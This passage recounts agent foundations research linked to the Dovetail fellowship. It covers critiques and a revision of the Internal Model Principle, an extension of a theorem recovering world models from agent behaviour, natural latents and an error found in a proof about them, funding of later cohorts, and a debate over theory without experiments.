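Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, consider the assumptions separately. Their regulation condition requires the system to eventually enter a set of good states and stay there, whatever state it starts in. This is stronger than Faustino's condition and excludes the agent that always steps right. If the controller also runs on its own once the system is in that set, it models the whole system there, including itself. A model in this sense can merge states as long as the merged states evolve consistently, so the even-odd controller counts as one.

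To give a model of the environment alone, the standard theorem must also assume that each environment state occurs in exactly one state of the settled system. Baltieri and colleagues find this assumption hard to motivate. Suppose the agent on the ring carries a switch that it never flips. Each target position then occurs in two settled states, one with the switch on and one with it off, so the assumption fails even though the agent tracks the target equally well. Faustino's version still works in this case, because ι can pick the states with the switch off.

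The Bayesian part reads the model backwards, from the controller's state to the robot's possible positions. In the walking robot example, the controller state "even" corresponds to the set of all even positions, so it can be treated as a belief that the robot is at one of them. After a step, the belief becomes "somewhere odd". This is a simple form of Bayesian filtering, which means updating beliefs about something hidden that changes over time, but it records only which positions are possible, not how probable each one is.

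It is a very limited form because observations never alter the beliefs and two different beliefs never overlap. A controller can't, for example, believe first that an object is at 1 or 2 and later that it is at 2 or 3. On the ring, each belief contains a single position. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the principle's notion of a model is a special case of a broader Bayesian one, which allows for controllers that learn from what they observe.

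This doesn't answer Thobani's objection, because the rock's grouped states have the same interpretation, first "the wave is high", then "the wave is low". The paper's account even supports the objection, since the model is a map that an outside observer draws between two systems and need not correspond to any mechanism inside the controller.

### Is it a selection theorem?

Faustino calls the principle a "selection theorem wannabe". Altair's formalism for the agent-like structure problem requires a way to score different policies, and Faustino thinks the principle can't provide one because α_C is unique, which leaves only one policy. His reason isn't quite right, because the world's rule α already includes the agent's behaviour, and the two agents on the ring have different policies with the same α_C. But this makes the problem worse, since the theorem can't be used to distinguish the good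 policy from the bad one.

Another problem is that the feedback condition already assumes some of the internal structure that a selection theorem should derive. Harwood concludes that the conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for agent-like behaviour. The ring supports both claims, because the agent that copes with an unreliable target violates the conditions and the agent that never finds its target satisfies them. The argument's conclusion also leaves out search and values, which Harwood counts as parts of agent-like structure.

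Other theorems come closer. Nayebi derives internal structure from low average regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible performance over a family of prediction tasks. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a procedure for recovering an agent's world model, with bounded error, from its behaviour. Both start from performance and allow for imperfection, which the Internal Model Principle does not.

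Faustino thought that the two extensions on Altair's original project list, one to approximate regulation and one to controllers that act on their environment, would together produce a selection theorem. Neither he nor Harwood proved the extensions in these posts. A later Dovetail fellow changed the theorem's assumptions instead.

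## After the first cohort: a revised theorem, natural latents and a larger fellowship

Faustino's last known research post came out on 30 April 2025. Dovetail continued to work on the question behind it, namely when good performance requires a model of the world.

### Faustino after April 2025

No public page says when Faustino's fellowship ended. Altair wrote in *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* in March 2025 that he was extending the fellowship by three or four months, which suggests it ended in June or July. The latest dated sign of Faustino's involvement is Harwood's acknowledgement of 17 May.

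There is no evidence that Faustino took part in a later cohort. The next cohort gave its closing talks in January and February 2026, and he is not among the speakers in Altair's schedule, *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion*, or the fellows who introduced themselves on LessWrong. Either list may be incomplete, since Altair promised more talks in the schedule. Dovetail's own list, *Our Writings*, doesn't help, because a copy from March 2026 omits even Harwood's post of May 2025. There is no known later post or paper by Faustino on any subject, and it is unclear what he did after his degree.

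### A principle turned around

A later fellow started from Faustino's and Harwood's posts and tried to repair the Internal Model Principle. The fellow first objects that the world may leave K, the set of good states, so the theorem's conclusion about K is of little use. The interesting part concerns only the smaller set of states that the world never leaves.

On that smaller set, feedback and observability together make the observation map γ one-to-one. The fellow assumes this directly instead, which makes the theorem look much less impressive. If every state has its own label, one can write down how the labels change, so just renaming a system's states would produce a "controller" that models it. The fellow suggests treating the principle as a definition of an internal model, which would have the same faults but make them easier to see. In fairness to Wonham, the fellow adds that the conditions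 have natural meanings in the linear systems for which engineers first developed the principle.

The fellow's own version reverses the direction of inference. The theorem in *Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II* starts with the world's update rule α and derives a rule for the controller. Here α is unknown, and one tries to work it out by looking inside the controller. As before, γ(x) is the controller's state when the world is in state x. A second function, which can be called ρ, gives the controller's plan, meaning the state it will be in one step later. The main assumption is that the controller carries out its plans:

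γ(α(x)) = ρ(x).

Whatever the world does next, it must end up in a state where the controller is as planned. The candidates for the next state are therefore

M(x) = {y : γ(y) = ρ(x)}.

The fellow defines the controller's internal model as this relation between each state and its candidates. If every state has exactly one candidate, the controller is an exact model of the world. As the fellow admits, there is nothing to prove, because "α(x) is in M(x)" only restates the assumption. But the definition is an improvement because it allows a model to be more or less informative. For example, the broken camera that always shows black has only one state, so M(x) contains every state of the world and the camera gives no information about which one is actual.

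The fellow's main example is a controller that pushes an object along the integers. A world state (p, c) consists of the object's position p and the controller's state c, which is −1, 0 or 1. At each step the object moves by c, and the controller chooses a new c. The aim is to bring the object to 0 and keep it there. A perfect controller does this as follows:

(3, 0) → (3, −1) → (2, −1) → (1, −1) → (0, 0) → (0, 0).

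A second controller avoids changing its state unless it has to. It gets the object close to 0 but can't stop it there, and from every start except (0, 0) it ends up in a loop:

(1, −1) → (0, −1) → (−1, 1) → (0, 1) → (1, −1).

Someone who knows that the world stays within these four states, but not how it moves among them, has 4⁴ = 256 possible update rules to consider. The controller is at −1 in two of the states and at 1 in the other two, so knowing its plan leaves two candidates for each next state, and 2⁴ = 16 rules remain. If the person also knows that no two states lead to the same state, knowing the plan reduces the possibilities from 24 to 4.

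Most of the useful information here comes from knowing which states the world stays in. Without that knowledge, the plan at (3, 0) shows only that c will be −1 at the next step, and the object could be at any integer. The plan also doesn't show that −1 moves the object left. The fellow regards finding a general way to express such facts as a crucial next step.

The new definition also fails to distinguish between the two agents on Faustino's ring of five squares. One agent waits for the target, while the other always steps right and may never meet it. Each agent's plan determines its own next position but not the target's, so both agents reduce the 25 possible next states to five. The bad agent's model is therefore exactly as informative as the good one's.

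The fellow counts five of the proposals in *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle* as at least partly met, all except optimization and randomness. This seems generous for the causal link between world and model. In the fellow's simplified version of Harwood's pair of clocks, the first clock gives an exact model of both if one knows that they always agree, even though neither affects the other. Thobani's rock also counts as a model once one knows which of its states go with which waves.

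Adding optimization is also difficult because checking that a controller performs well requires knowing how the world responds to it, which the revised version treats as unknown. The fellow called the work very preliminary and planned a longer, formal preprint, but none seems to have appeared.

### What an agent's choices give away

The fellow ideally wanted a theorem like the one in *General agents contain world models*, which assumes that an agent performs well and derives that it has a world model. Santiago Cifuentes, who joined Dovetail in November 2025, extended that theorem directly in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026).

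The method works by offering an agent choices. Suppose pushing a stuck door opens it with probability 0.3, and someone wants to learn this number from an agent that is good at achieving goals involving the door. The agent will push the door 100 times. If it first raises its left hand, it succeeds when the door opens at most k times. If it first raises its right hand, it succeeds when the door opens more than k times. A good agent chooses the option more likely to succeed, so it raises its right hand when k is 10 and its left when k is 50. It switches near 30, which reveals the probability. Repeating this for every action and outcome gives a model of the whole environment.

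The original proof assumed that the agent never chooses at random. An agent that does might have been an exception to the theorem, because random methods sometimes solve a problem with less understanding of it. Cifuentes gives the example of testing whether a number is prime, where a random method needs less number theory than the efficient non-random one.

Cifuentes shows that a randomizing agent still reveals the environment if its chance of success is always more than half of the best possible. Half would not be enough, because an agent could toss a coin to decide which hand to raise and then do its best. It would succeed half the time for any k, which is at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door. If the agent always achieves at least 90% of the best possible chance of success, Cifuentes's bound puts the estimate for the door within about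 0.07 of the truth. The error shrinks towards zero as the number of pushes grows.

A second extension covers agents that see only part of their environment. Cifuentes also weakens the original theorem's requirement that the agent succeed at all goals up to a certain length, the number of which grows doubly exponentially with the length. The weaker version requires success only at goals that combine two alternatives. The number of these goals grows singly exponentially, so the requirement is still demanding.

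### Natural latents

As a group, Altair's first fellows also read posts by John Wentworth on natural latents. The posts address the related question of when two minds that model the same world must share a concept. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) build the idea from two conditions on a latent variable, a variable that nobody observes directly.

The first condition is mediation. A die might be either fair or loaded so that it lands on six half the time. The rolls are related, because a run of sixes suggests that the die is loaded and that more sixes will follow. But once someone knows which kind of die it is, earlier rolls don't help predict later ones, so the kind of die mediates between the rolls.

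The second condition, redundancy, requires that each observation alone determine the latent. A single roll is not enough, because if both kinds of die are equally likely at first, one six raises the probability of the loaded die only to 75%. If the observations are instead two batches of 1,000 rolls, either batch identifies the kind of die almost certainly. The kind of die is then approximately a natural latent over the two batches, because it meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's own example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, which one can measure from any large chunk and which accounts for everything that separate chunks have in common.

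Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two batches but explain them with different latents, each of which mediates between the batches. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's must determine it, because both batches contain Alice's latent and anything they share has to pass through Bob's. The converse also holds. Bob could use the whole first batch as his latent, or the second, since each counts as a mediator. Alice can therefore be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's only if she could recover it from either batch, which is the redundancy condition. This matters for AI because people would like a guarantee that they can translate an AI's concepts into their own.

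The guarantee applies only where natural latents exist, and they often don't. An exact natural latent requires a quantity that each observation determines with certainty, and the observations must be independent once that quantity is known.

During a Dovetail project, Harwood and a colleague, Jeremy, found a serious mistake in this line of research. Wentworth and Lorell had claimed in a post to have proved that a partly random latent stays approximately redundant when it is redrawn using only one of the observations. Their proof kept only the leading terms of an approximation, because the rest were supposed to vanish as certain differences between probabilities shrank. But the construction shrank the probabilities too, so the rest didn't vanish. Jeremy posted a counterexample in which the new error was more than ten times the larger of the original errors. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar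 cases and dismissed them as numerical error. They confirmed the problem, found examples in which the ratio grows without limit, and thought the problem was more than 80% likely to be fatal to a large part of their theory. They later proved a narrower result that they hoped would help with the repair. Harwood's side was more optimistic, because a search had found no counterexample to the larger claim the proof was meant to support, that a natural latent with some randomness implies a nearly as good one without any.

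Faustino doesn't appear in that exchange, and no known post on natural latents lists him as an author. Of the contributor profiles on Dovetail's site, only Daniel C's mentions natural latents.

### A larger fellowship

Dovetail (2025) advertised a new round with money from the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of speculative research. Harwood now led the group with Altair. They planned to add four to six people, preferably in the UK, on ten-week fellowships that could become a year of full-time work. Pay was £36,000 a year pro rata, or about £6,900 for ten full-time weeks. The possible extension to a year was the important change, because Dovetail warned that results usually take longer than ten weeks. It estimated that learning the background would take about six weeks, which would leave four for research.

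The suggested projects had changed too. The two 2024 ideas that built on the Internal Model Principle were gone, and the other two remained. The new suggestions included Wentworth and Lorell's problem about latents without randomness and finding a more plausible set of goals for *General agents contain world models*. Cifuentes's work on goals with two alternatives partly addresses that last problem.

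At least seven people took part in the next cohort. Their subjects included the reward hypothesis (roughly, that rewards can express any goal), the meaning of "world model" in different fields, and when a finite machine can describe an agent. *Research Fellowship (2026)* (2026) advertised another ten-week round, with a deadline of 17 May 2026, open only to UK residents with the right to work there.

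### Theorems without experiments

In 2025 Altair defended the lack of experiments in agent foundations. Powerful agents don't exist yet, so nobody can experiment on them, and he thinks researchers need to better understand the information they have more than they need new information. He compared the field to the theory of computation, where someone who has the idea of a computing machine can work out a great deal about what such machines can do without building one.

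A critical reader replied that experiments show whether a piece of mathematics describes anything real, since countless elegant models don't and people mostly hear about the few that do. The critic suggested that the theory of computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal version. Current AI models are somewhat agentic and easy to test, and humans can be studied too. If a theory of agents explains nothing about either, the critic saw no reason to trust it about the first powerful AI, which may be a tangle of parts with no clear goal.

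Another reader defended Altair's approach with examples such as Einstein's thought experiments, information theory and Turing machines. The critic answered that such ideas succeeded because scientists then tested and corrected them. That reply is more convincing for relativity than for Turing machines, whose basic theorems needed no experiment. The critic's point about existing systems is harder to answer, but some of Dovetail's own work could address it. Cifuentes's procedure needs only an agent that someone can give goals to and observe, so researchers could try it on a current AI agent in a simulated world and compare the probabilities they recover with the simulation's actual probabilities.
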